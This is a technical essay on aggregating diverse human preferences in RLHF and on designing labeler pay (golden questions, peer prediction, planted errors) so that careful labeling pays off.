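A better method of fitting the reward can't solve the general problem. Imagine a second population in which every student, rich or poor, loses 0.34 from hearing about the grant. They choose it $\sigma(-0.34) = 41.5\%$ of the time, as the original students do. If each student gives one anonymous comparison, the two datasets are statistically identical. But hearing about the grant benefits the original population and harms the second, so any method that gets one right gets the other wrong.

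This happens because the logistic function is curved. If the chance of picking an answer rose linearly with the utility gap, the overall win rate would determine the average gap, whatever the mix of people. Halpern and colleagues note that with any other choice curve, different populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities.

Asking each student twice would help tell the two populations apart. If students choose independently each time, 69% of the first population would give the same answer twice, against 51% of the second. But this works only because the choices are noisy. Siththaranjan and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers labelers who always pick the answer they prefer. Repeating the question can't reveal how strong their preferences are, because multiplying all of a labeler's utilities by 100 would leave every choice the same.

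### How much average utility is at risk

No method can always find the best policy, so Gölz and colleagues use distortion to measure how far short each method can fall. They take the ratio in the limit of unlimited comparisons, then find its worst case over every population, every reference policy and every permitted KL divergence from that policy.

Utilities in their model run from 0 to 1, so a user with $\beta = \ln 99$, about 4.6, would pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. The Pell Grant example fits this scale if high-income students value the answer that mentions the grant at 0 and the one that omits it at 0.1, low-income students value them at 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 10. Mentioning the grant then has an average utility of 0.20, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 for omitting it.

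That ratio depends on the zero points, which can't be determined from comparisons. If the high-income students valued the answers at 0.9 and 1.0 instead, they would make the same choices, but the averages would be 0.92 and 0.80 and the ratio would be only 1.15. Distortion takes the worst case over all zero points, so it doesn't require choosing one, but it gives only an upper bound on the ratio, not a prediction of it.

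Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

For large $\beta$ this is about $\beta/2$. It equals 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, 2.34 at $\beta = 4.6$ and 5.0 at $\beta = 10$.

The proof uses a population with $\beta = 4.6$ and a long list of answers, one of them special. About 18.7% of users value the special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81.3% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When users compare the special answer with an ordinary one, the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so each answer wins half the time. Ordinary answers also split evenly against each other, so the comparisons can't be used to identify the special answer. Yet its average utility is 0.187, while each of the others has 0.081, a ratio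 of 2.3. Making the majority's preference weaker raises the ratio to 2.34.

With two or more comparisons per user, an elaborate method could look for patterns within each person's choices. But the same floor applies to any method that gives little probability to an answer that loses every head-to-head vote, including ordinary RLHF and most voting rules that people consider sensible.

### Nash learning reaches the floor

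Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses the win rates between pairs directly instead of a single score, and looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other permitted policy. In the example with A, B and C, it would always give A, which beats both B and C, regardless of how often C appears in the pool. If majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), it gives a mixture of the three.

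The proof of its guarantee is short. Let $L = 1/4$, the slope of $\sigma$ at zero, and let $\ell = (\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12)/\beta$, the slope of the straight line from the middle of the curve to its height at $\beta$. The curve flattens as it rises, so $\ell$ is smaller than $L$, and for any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u - v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\,(L\,u - \ell\, v)$$

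Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility of a policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy beats $\pi^*$ at least half the time, so the left side, averaged over users and answers, is at least zero. The right side is therefore also at least zero, which gives $L\,U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) \ge \ell\,U(\pi^*)$. So the ratio $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi_{\text{Nash}})$ is at most $L/\ell$, which equals the floor.

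Nash learning still fails the low-income students. The Pell Grant example has only two answers, and the one that mentions the grant loses the vote, so Nash learning leaves the grant out, just as RLHF does. The resulting ratio of 2.5 is within the guarantee of 5.0.

RLHF with no limit on its distance from the reference policy picks the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is never more than the floor squared and, for large $\beta$, is at least about $\beta$, or twice the floor. At $\beta = 4.6$, the distortion is between 2.34 (the floor) and 5.5 (the floor squared).

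### When the comparisons don't match the reference policy

In practice, RLHF keeps the model close to a reference policy. Under this constraint, Gölz and colleagues found a much worse case, in which distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$. Their construction has three answers, a, b and c, and the numbers below follow it with $\beta = 10$.

| Users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
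| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

Suppose c appears in comparisons 100,000 times as often as a or b. Nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from comparisons with c, which both almost always lose. Answer a wins about 2.2 times in 10,000 and b about 2.5 times, because the tiny minority reliably picks b over c. The fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a. Users who compared a and b directly would choose a 73% of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to change the ranking.

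This would be harmless if the model could give c, which has both the highest score and the highest utility. But suppose the reference policy produces a and b about equally often and almost never produces c, so training can't make c likely without exceeding the permitted distance from that policy. That leaves a and b, which the reward ranks in the wrong order. The trained model gives b and achieves about one five-hundredth of the utility possible within that limit. With the same data and the same limit, Nash learning would achieve at least one fifth.

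In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue that this result depends on the mismatch and isn't a basic property of RLHF. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the first had left the matched case open. The new paper studies RLHF with clipped rewards, which cuts off extreme scores before training the policy. Let $B$ be a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the reference policy produces it. In what the paper calls a representative regime for the strength of the KL penalty, distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. If an answer is 1,000 times as common in the comparisons as in the reference policy's output, the corresponding $B$ is only about 7.

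When labelers compare answers drawn from the reference policy, RLHF's distortion is of order $\beta$, which matches the best possible method up to a constant. According to the conference's lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, diverse user preferences alone do not usually cause RLHF to break down.

The two papers don't contradict each other. The table sets out what each method's worst case looks like for large $\beta$.

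| Comparisons | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers drawn independently from the reference policy | about $\beta/2$ | order $\beta$, with clipped rewards |
| Both drawn independently from some other distribution | about $\beta/2$ | order $\beta B$ with clipping, up to log factors; can be exponential in $\beta$ without it |
| The choice of one answer depends on the other | about $\beta/2$ | no bound, without clipping |

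"Order $\beta$" leaves out a constant factor, so the reply doesn't show that RLHF is as good as Nash learning at any particular precision. But it does remove the main theoretical reason to expect RLHF to fail badly, as long as the developer controls where the comparisons come from.

The last row matters for leaderboards as well as training. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley-Terry model to users' votes between anonymous answers. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and warn that its ranking could be very sensitive to this uneven sampling.

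### Different policies for different groups

All these results assume that everyone gets the same policy. If the admissions chatbot knew which students came from low-income families, it could mention the grant only to them. Average utility would rise by 2.0, compared with 1.2 for telling everyone.

Training a separate policy for each group is easy when groups don't overlap. But a student may be low-income, a first-generation applicant and a recent immigrant, and training a policy for every combination would leave very little data for each. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) gives a method that handles overlapping groups with one comparison per user. It keeps a policy for each group and serves each user a weighted mixture of their groups' policies. Each new comparison updates all of that user's groups. With enough data,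 every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single policy for that group. The data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group with 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10%.

The guarantee improves when members of a group have similar preferences. If they share a favorite answer that the policy is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. The earlier lower bound on distortion still applies if group membership is unrelated to preferences.

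Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person for training, and to measure utility on people held out from training. They defined six overlapping groups by traits such as age, coffee expertise and working from home, and recorded the distortion for the group that fared worst. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as each of them.

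| Method | Coffee: worst-off group's distortion | Sky question: worst-off group's distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for each mix of groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one policy for all | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, training one policy for everyone raised average utility but left the worst-off group further from its own best policy than no training did. On the sky question, training helped with every method, partly because the untrained policy gave one of two factually wrong answers a third of the time.

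These simulated choices followed the ratings with no noise except in ties. The theory provides no finite guarantee for that case, but the losses were small, so the worst cases in the theorems may be much worse than what ordinary disagreement produces. However, the tests covered only choices among four coffees or six answers to a harmless question, and neither included RLHF. The researchers had also seen the coffee data before choosing the groups. To use the method, a developer has to specify the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, and many users may not want to disclose their income.

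### Choosing which answers to compare

The most practical lesson for a company that uses ordinary RLHF is to have labelers compare two answers drawn independently from the reference policy. Ranking several answers at once also meets this condition if they are all independent samples from that policy. Comparisons from an older model don't meet it, and neither do pairs that always match a strong model's answer with a weak model's. When the company replaces the reference policy, it should collect new comparisons or at least check how much the answers have changed.

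If collecting new comparisons costs too much, reweighting the old ones can help. Suppose A, B and C each make up a third of the comparison pool, but the reference policy produces A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%. The unweighted fit ranks B first. To correct for the mismatch, each answer gets a ratio, its frequency under the reference policy divided by its frequency in the pool, and the loss on each comparison is multiplied by the ratios of both answers. This gives A-B comparisons a weight of about 1.8 and those involving C a weight of about 0.4. A then ranks first, with a Borda score of 55.5% against 50.5% for B. Reweighting can't recover answers missing from the old pool, and very large weights make the result depend on a handful of labels.

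Companies often prefer to choose comparisons adaptively, because labels on likely answers are more useful. Adaptive selection is safe if the training method corrects for it. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm can draw one answer from the current policy and the other at random from the rest, and it divides each result by the probability of selecting that pair. On the sky question, about 670 comparisons chosen this way did as well as the full run of over 1,300 chosen at random. A plain Bradley-Terry fit doesn't make this correction, so the company should log how it selected each pair, along with the full split of votes.

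Matched sampling removes only the loss caused by the mismatch. If the admissions chatbot's reference policy mentions the grant half the time and students compare answers sampled from that policy, the sampling is ideal, but the fitted gap is still $-0.34$.

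## Paying labelers so that careful work is worth their while

Those students at least had an opinion about the answers. A labeler on a flat fee who picks without reading has none to give.

It is hard to say how common this is. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform that hires people to produce training data, and complained that others there "tried to cheat and scam the system". One anonymous post is weak evidence. They also cite work that found noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but those rates include honest disagreement as well as carelessness. Their own experiment, described below, provides better evidence, since some of the paid participants got about one in five clear-cut comparisons wrong.

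*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) points out that major labeling platforms let an AI model fill in a label first, for a person to review. This gives labelers another, newer shortcut, because accepting the suggestion unread takes no effort.

### What the contract has to do

Let $\theta$ be the labeler's effort, from 0 for none to 1 for full care. The labeler gains utility $G(w)$ from being paid $w$ and loses utility $E(\theta)$ from the effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues assume that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, so the labeler is risk-averse and prefers a guaranteed $20 to a coin toss between $10 and $30. They also assume that each further bit of effort lowers utility by at least as much as the last.

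The company gets data worth $\mu(\theta)$, minus what it pays. It can't see $\theta$, so it offers a base $w_0$ plus a bonus $b$ for passing a test on golden questions. If $P(\theta)$ is the chance of passing, the labeler expects

$$V(\theta) = \big(1 - P(\theta)\big)\, G(w_0) + P(\theta)\, G(w_0 + b) - E(\theta)$$

A workable contract must satisfy two constraints. The participation constraint is $V(\theta) \ge U_0$, where $U_0$ is what the labeler could get by doing something else. The incentive constraint is $V(\theta) \ge V(\theta')$ for every other effort level $\theta'$.

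The chance of passing depends on what effort does to the labels. Take a golden question that a fully careful labeler gets right with probability $a$. In the coin-flip version of the model, where $\theta$ is the share of comparisons read carefully, the chance of a right answer is

$$\tfrac12 + \theta\,\big(a - \tfrac12\big)$$

In the Bradley-Terry version, the choice precision $\beta$ equals effort $\theta$, and the chance is $\sigma(\beta g)$, where $g = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ is the score gap between the two answers. Both formulas give $a$ at full effort and 50% at zero effort, but they differ a good deal in between.

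### How large a bonus

Suppose a batch contains 20 golden questions, a careful labeler gets each right 95% of the time, and effort works as in the coin-flip version. The table gives the chance of passing at two pass marks.

| Effort | Right on each golden question | Passes with 16 of 20 | Passes with 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 96.4% | 70.5% |
| 70% | 81.5% | 69.4% | 25.6% |
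| None | 50% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

A pass mark of 16 looks sensible. Nearly every careful labeler passes and nearly every guesser fails. Now suppose that reading the whole batch carefully costs the labeler the equivalent of $10, spread evenly over the comparisons, and ignore risk aversion for the moment. The last 30% of effort costs $3 and raises the chance of passing by 30.3 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if

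$$b \times (0.997 - 0.694) \ge 3, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b \ge \$9.89$$

In general, the smallest sufficient bonus is the cost of the extra effort divided by the increase in the chance of passing. At this bonus, though, the labeler won't make full effort, because about 85% effort saves $1.50 and still passes more than nine times in ten, which leaves the labeler better off than either 70% or 100%. To make the last 10% of effort worthwhile, the bonus must be about $30, because that effort raises the chance of passing by only 3.3 points. For full effort to be the labeler's best choice among all possible levels, the bonus must be about $99.

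Raising the pass mark is far cheaper. If passing requires 18 out of 20, a bonus of about $10.80 makes full effort the labeler's best choice. If their next-best job would leave them $15 better off, a base of $15 satisfies the participation constraint. The company then pays $25 on average, exactly the value of the labeler's time and effort. With a pass mark of 16, it would pay nearly $99 for the same work, because it can't set the base below zero to get the money back.

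The drawback of the higher mark is that it denies the bonus to 7.5% of labelers who did everything right. A labeler who doesn't mind risk will accept that, but most people would want extra pay for the risk, and they might reasonably feel cheated if they missed out.

### Why more golden questions help so slowly

Using more golden questions reduces the role of luck in whether a labeler passes. If labelers' effort were fixed at some distance above the pass mark, their chance of failing would shrink exponentially with the number of questions $n$, as in ordinary hypothesis testing. A 1% failure rate with 100 questions would fall to 1 in 10,000 with about 200.

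But labelers respond to the test. As it gets more accurate, a safety margin above the pass mark becomes wasted effort, and they cut it. Liu, Cai and colleagues work out how far. In their simplest case, each golden question yields a score with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, the company pays the bonus if the average score exceeds a mark $m$, and utility is linear in the bonus. A little more effort raises the labeler's expected bonus at the rate on the left, and the labeler stops where this equals the marginal cost of effort on the right:

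$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\; e^{-n(\theta - m)^2/2} = E'(\theta)$$

The left side is a bell curve centred on the pass mark, and it gets taller and narrower as $n$ grows. Solving for the labeler's margin gives $\theta - m \approx \sqrt{\ln n / n}$ for large $n$. The random error in the average score is $1/\sqrt n$, so the margin is only about $\sqrt{\ln n}$ standard errors: 2.1 with 100 questions and 3.0 with 10,000. (At a fixed level of effort, it would have grown tenfold.) The chance of failing is therefore of order

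$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \ln n}}$$

Asking a hundred times as many questions cuts it by a factor of only about 14. The company can't avoid this by holding effort at the level it wants, because it then has to raise the pass mark toward that level. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove the same rate for a broad family of tests and show that no bonus scheme can improve on it in general. The company's loss relative to seeing effort directly also shrinks at this rate, since it comes mostly from compensating labelers for risk.

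The slow rate depends on labelers being able to reduce their effort by any amount. If the labeler in the example could choose only between guessing, 70% effort and full effort, a bonus of $10.09 with the pass mark at 16 would be enough. Frick and co-authors had earlier found exponential improvement in a model with a finite number of effort levels. A continuous choice seems more realistic for labeling, since a labeler can always skim one more comparison.

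Paying for each golden question separately works better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the company's loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and that no contract can make it shrink at a faster rate. In the example, a little over $1.11 for each right answer would make full effort worthwhile. A careful labeler would earn about $21, with a standard deviation of $1.10, compared with a standard deviation of $2.90 under the bonus that requires 18 right answers. If labelers didn't mind risk, paying per question would achieve the ideal result with a single golden question, because only average pay would matter.

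Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in the bonus because the company can set the level of effort through the pass mark. With pay per answer, the labeler chooses the level, adding effort until the extra pay no longer justifies it.

### Choosing golden questions

All this assumes that labelers' performance on golden questions reflects their performance on the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for choosing golden questions. First, the correct answer should be nearly certain, so that a wrong answer suggests low effort. One of their examples of a bad golden question has labelers choose between two competent, largely overlapping replies to a request for the history of the bed. Second, golden questions should look like the others, or labelers will concentrate on them and guess on the rest.

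They use an existing reward model to find candidate golden questions, choosing the comparisons on which its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of six preference datasets, the predictions of the model they used matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time for the tenth of comparisons furthest from 50%. They recommend a few tens of golden questions, up to a hundred, and suggest that experts check the candidates, which matters because a reward model's prediction can be far from 50% on a majority view as well as on a fact.

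To test the criteria, they recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person picked the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions. For half the participants, the golden questions were ordinary-looking comparisons that a reward model scored as more than 99.99% certain. The other half saw the same two comparisons labeled as attention checks, with an instruction to pick a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus of half the base payment by getting both right. Accuracy on the other seven comparisons, which also had fairly clear answers, was the measure of quality.

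| Golden questions | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labeled as attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good labelers from bad ones somewhat better, as the theory predicts. I wouldn't lean on the difference, though.

If ten people in each half had missed a golden question, the standard error on the 4-point difference between the two gaps would be about 7 points. Two golden questions are also very few, since a guesser gets both right a quarter of the time. The researchers offered both halves the same bonus, so the experiment measures how well the questions sort labelers, not whether the money made anyone work harder. Liu, Cai and colleagues do cite an older crowdsourcing study by Christopher Harris, which found that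 rewards based on such questions improved accuracy.

In the Bradley-Terry version of the model, questions that careful labelers almost always get right catch people who guess but rarely catch people who skim. If careful labelers get a question right 99.99% of the time, the score gap is 9.2, and a labeler working at half precision still gets it right 99% of the time. The questions most sensitive to a small loss of precision are those that careful labelers get right about 92% of the time. A sensible set would include some of these, with labelers scored over many questions so that one honest mistake has little effect.

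Labelers can also defeat golden questions by working together. If a company shows everyone the same few, labelers can easily spot them by comparing the questions they were given, so the company needs a large pool of golden questions and should keep replacing them.

### Asking the same labeler twice

Many comparisons have no near-certain answer, and a company may want to check effort on those too. The usual method is to have an expert relabel a sample and count how often the labeler agrees. Liu, Wang and colleagues show why this works badly when tastes differ. Suppose careful people split 70 to 30 on a typical comparison, and so do experts. A careful labeler then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons agrees 56.4% of the time, a difference so small that detecting it takes a huge sample.

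On three of the four real datasets examined, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per labeler to reduce error rates to a reasonable level. That is a large part of the output of someone who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, and a company that can afford so much expert time might as well have the experts do the labeling.

Their alternative is to show the labeler some comparisons twice, well apart, and count how often the two choices match. If $\eta$ is the share of comparisons the labeler reads carefully, the chance of a match is

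$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\eta\,(1 - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ measures how unsteady even a careful labeler is. With $\delta = 0.02$, a value they use in their simulations, the fully careful labeler matches 99% of the time and the one who guesses on a fifth matches 89%. Near that level of effort, each repeated comparison is worth almost 100 expert checks. It also needs no expert, and it doesn't penalize anyone for having unusual tastes.

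Whether the method works depends on $\delta$. It works if the 70-to-30 split arises because 70% of people firmly prefer one answer and 30% firmly prefer the other. If instead each person wavers, picking the first answer 70% of the time, a careful labeler also matches their own earlier choice only 58% of the time, and the method loses its advantage over expert checks. A company should therefore measure $\delta$ on labelers it trusts, separately for each kind of task, before it pays anyone by this method.

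Labelers can also be consistent without being careful. Someone who always picks the longer answer will give the same label each time a comparison is repeated, as will someone who pastes every comparison into the same chatbot and gets the same reply. The formula models careless labels as coin flips, so it can miss these labelers. A company that uses repeats therefore still needs golden questions on which the lazy rule gives the wrong answer, such as a short correct reply against a long wrong one.

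### Paying for agreement with other labelers

Peer prediction pays labelers according to how their reports relate to those of other labelers, so nobody has to know the right answer. In the simplest form, output agreement, a labeler earns 1 for matching a peer's report and 0 otherwise. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) uses output agreement as its motivating example.

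Output agreement, which pays a labeler 1 for matching another labeler's answer and 0 otherwise, can pay more for careless work than for honest work on preference data. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so honest work would have earned them an average of 0.726 per comparison under this rule. If they had all picked whichever answer came first on the screen, they would have earned 1 without reading anything. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no labeler can gain by behaving differently while the others keep doing the same. Labelers who do read the answers also have a reason to misreport. A labeler who slightly prefers B but expects most people to pick A earns more by reporting A, and the data then understate disagreement.

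According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), early designs also had uninformative equilibria that paid better than honesty. The original method, by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, treats each report as a forecast of a peer's report and pays for its accuracy. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but the company has to know in advance how often each judgment occurs and how strongly labelers' judgments are related. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) modifies the method so that, for yes-or-no judgments, honesty generally pays more than any other equilibrium.

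Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment specifically for comparisons. Suppose a labeler compares A with B. The company finds two other labelers, one who compared a third answer C with B and another who compared C with A. Write each report as $+1$ if the labeler picked the answer named first and $-1$ otherwise. The payment is

$$s_{AB}\, s_{CB} - s_{AB}\, s_{CA}$$

A labeler who picks A thus gains if a peer finds C better than B and loses if a peer finds C better than A. If A really is better than B, then C is more likely to beat B than to beat A, whatever C's own score. For example, if A scores 2, C scores 1 and B scores 0, C beats B 73% of the time and beats A 27% of the time, so reporting A earns 0.92 on average and reporting B loses 0.92. If everyone guesses, or everyone picks the first answer, the gains and losses cancel and the average pay is zero. Adding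 2 to every payment keeps payments from going negative without changing anyone's incentives.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this payment, and that no other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more. Reversing every answer pays equally well, but labelers are unlikely to settle on it. Chen and colleagues also tested the payment on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. With the real rankings, over 75% of people would have received a positive payment, compared with about half when random choices replaced the rankings.

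However, they chose those 249 people to be alike. All were women aged 30 to 49 who had taken more than five minutes over the task, and they were mostly raised in the same parts of Japan. The proof assumes that labelers are interchangeable before they see the answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail on political questions and others where tastes are polarized, because a labeler matched with peers from the opposite camp can gain by misreporting. Additional tests with less similar people still favored honesty.

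A shared shortcut is a more serious threat to RLHF. The proof covers labelers who report their judgment, distort it or ignore it, but not labelers who base their reports on something else that all of them can see. Suppose everyone picks the longer answer. Comparisons by length never contradict each other, so if A is longer than C and C is longer than B, a labeler comparing A with B earns the maximum of 2. Averaged over which of the three answers serves as the third, picking by length earns 0.67 per comparison, while honest choices among answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 earn only 0.33 because honest judgments are noisy. Picking by length is also an equilibrium, since anyone who deviates while the others go by length earns less.

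*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) contains a general version of this argument. Under the peer-prediction schemes it covers, labelers can coordinate on a low-quality signal that takes little effort, and doing so can pay all of them more than honest work. The company can counter this by checking some reports against known answers, but it then needs at least as many checks as if it based pay on the checks alone. A company that already has good golden questions therefore has little reason to add pay for agreement.

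Most of these guarantees concern a labeler's average score, but people who dislike risk or must reach some total to earn a bonus don't maximize an average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, 2025) asks for a stronger property: honesty should give at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any given score. No existing mechanism has this property without strong assumptions. A company can get it by turning scores into lottery tickets for a fixed prize, but the payments then often distinguish less well between good and bad work. For judgments with two possible answers, Zhang proposes a mechanism that preserves more of this distinction.

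Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, address effort and honesty together, in a model built on the same assumptions as reward modeling. They set out three requirements for a payment scheme, each aimed at one of the problems above. Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility addresses labelers who coordinate on not reading, $\omega$-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility addresses labelers who read and then misreport, and effort competitiveness addresses pay that fails to reward extra care. They "hope to prove" that their proposed scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, meets all three requirements, so it is still a research proposal that a company could not yet rely on.

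### When an AI suggests the label

Suppose the labeling tool shows an AI model's suggested answer, which is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. A labeler who checks the suggestion with effort $e$ catches an error with probability $q(e)$, so the submitted label is right with probability

$$1 - \varepsilon\,\big(1 - q(e)\big)$$

A labeler who accepts every AI suggestion achieves accuracy $1 - \varepsilon$ with no effort, so the earlier test becomes useless. If the AI gets 99% of golden questions right, this labeler gets at least 16 out of 20 right practically every time, slightly more often than a careful person working alone.

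Paying more for accuracy is a very expensive way to get labelers to check the AI's suggestions. Suppose checking a suggestion takes effort that the labeler values at 10 cents, and catches any error. If the company pays $R$ for each correct label and the AI's error rate is $\varepsilon$, checking raises the labeler's expected pay by $\varepsilon R$, so $R$ must be at least 10 cents divided by $\varepsilon$. That is 50 cents when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, $2 at 5% and $10 at 1%. At 1%, the company pays $10 per label to get 10 cents' worth of effort, and nearly all of the money goes to labels that the AI had already got right.

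Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse, building on a result by Bastani and Cachon. They prove that when pay is linear in the number of correct labels and labelers don't mind risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. More elaborate rules may slow this growth, but under any rule that depends only on label accuracy and never makes payments negative, the utility labelers get from their pay must still grow at least in proportion to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The result also covers ordinary golden questions and agreement checks.

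When an AI model is rarely wrong, it may matter little if labelers accept its suggestions for factual labels. But a company that collects preferences is paying to learn what people think, and if labelers accept the suggestions, it gets the model's preferences instead.

The remedy is to plant errors. On a random fraction $\rho$ of items, the company deliberately shows a wrong suggestion, and it pays a bonus $b$ to labelers who correct it. The labeler can't tell which items these are without checking, so the reward for effort now depends on $\rho$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Under the model's assumptions, the labeler picks the effort at which

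$$\rho\, G(b)\, q'(e) = c'(e)$$

where $c(e)$ is the cost of effort. With errors planted in 5% of items, a $2 bonus for each one caught makes a 10-cent check worthwhile. It costs the company an average of 10 cents per item, however good the AI becomes.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output, which is easy to do at scale, or reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected, which are harder to recognize but limited in number. The company also has to know the right answer for each planted item, so on preference data the method, like golden questions, can only use comparisons whose answer is nearly certain.

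In two simulations, one with survey data on US politicians and one with protein data, Yin and colleagues combined planted errors with careful selection of which items to label. They matched the statistical precision of standard methods for about 80% less money on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. But the simulated labelers followed the model's own formulas for effort and cost, so the savings don't show how real people would respond.

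Planting errors is also harder when labelers copy comparisons into a private chatbot, because the company has no suggestion to tamper with. It can still include comparisons that current chatbots get wrong and people get right, but Yin and colleagues call this a second-best option because it distorts the mix of tasks. The company then can't choose every golden question by a reward model's confidence, since the comparisons with the highest confidence are likely to be easy for a labeler's chatbot too.

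## Telling carelessness from real disagreement

Golden questions only work where someone knows the answer, and on most comparisons nobody does. When 60% of labelers pick A and 40% pick B, the company has to work out what caused the split. At least three quite different groups of labelers could produce it.

| Labelers | Pick A | Two labelers disagree | One labeler gives different answers on two occasions | Press "no preference" when they can |
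|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly toward A and picks it 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, and 80% have no preference and flip a coin | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Ordinary preference data consist of anonymous choices between two answers, so they can supply only the first two columns of figures, which are the same for every group. But the company should treat the groups differently. It can safely average the first group's labels. Averaging the second group's labels overrides a large minority, and most people in the third group don't mind which answer they get.

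Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that such data determine only the overall split. With a split of 60 to 40, the share of labelers who have no preference could be anything from zero to 80%. If two groups have the same split but different shares of such labelers, a test that uses only these labels to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of the groups, however many labels it uses.

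The other two columns require extra data. Let $p_i$ be the chance that labeler $i$ picks A, and $\bar p$ its average. Two different labelers disagree with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. One labeler, asked twice, disagrees with their earlier choice with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging the second over labelers and subtracting it from the first gives

$$\Pr(\text{two labelers disagree}) - \Pr(\text{one labeler changes}) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

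The difference is therefore the lasting part of the disagreement, which is 0, 48 and 8 percentage points in the three rows. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another on 27.4% of comparisons. Nearly all of that would have been inconsistency if they had also changed their own answers 25% of the time, but most of it would have been lasting disagreement if they had changed them only 5% of the time. The formula assumes that a labeler's two answers are independent apart from the labeler's own leaning, so a labeler who remembers the first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

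Extreme cases are easy to separate. Firm camps never change their answers, so 20 repeats would be enough to rule out the first row. Telling 48% from 40% takes about 300 repeats, which is more than any company will collect on a single comparison, so a company would have to pool repeats across similar comparisons. A "no preference" button separates these two rows almost at once. Saravanan and colleagues, who tested only simulated labelers, needed both repeats and the button to choose reliably between averaging the labels, personalizing the answers and asking for more information.

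A fourth group clicks at random without reading the answers. On repeated questions they look just like people with no preference, and they can't be expected to press the right button. Golden questions separate the two groups, because a careful labeler with no preference between two condolence messages will still notice a dangerous dose.

### Choosing among three answers

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that if each labeler makes only one choice between two answers, the data can't reveal what types of labeler there are, even with infinitely many labelers. One choice among three answers is enough, so a company that can't ask anyone twice can show three answers instead of two.

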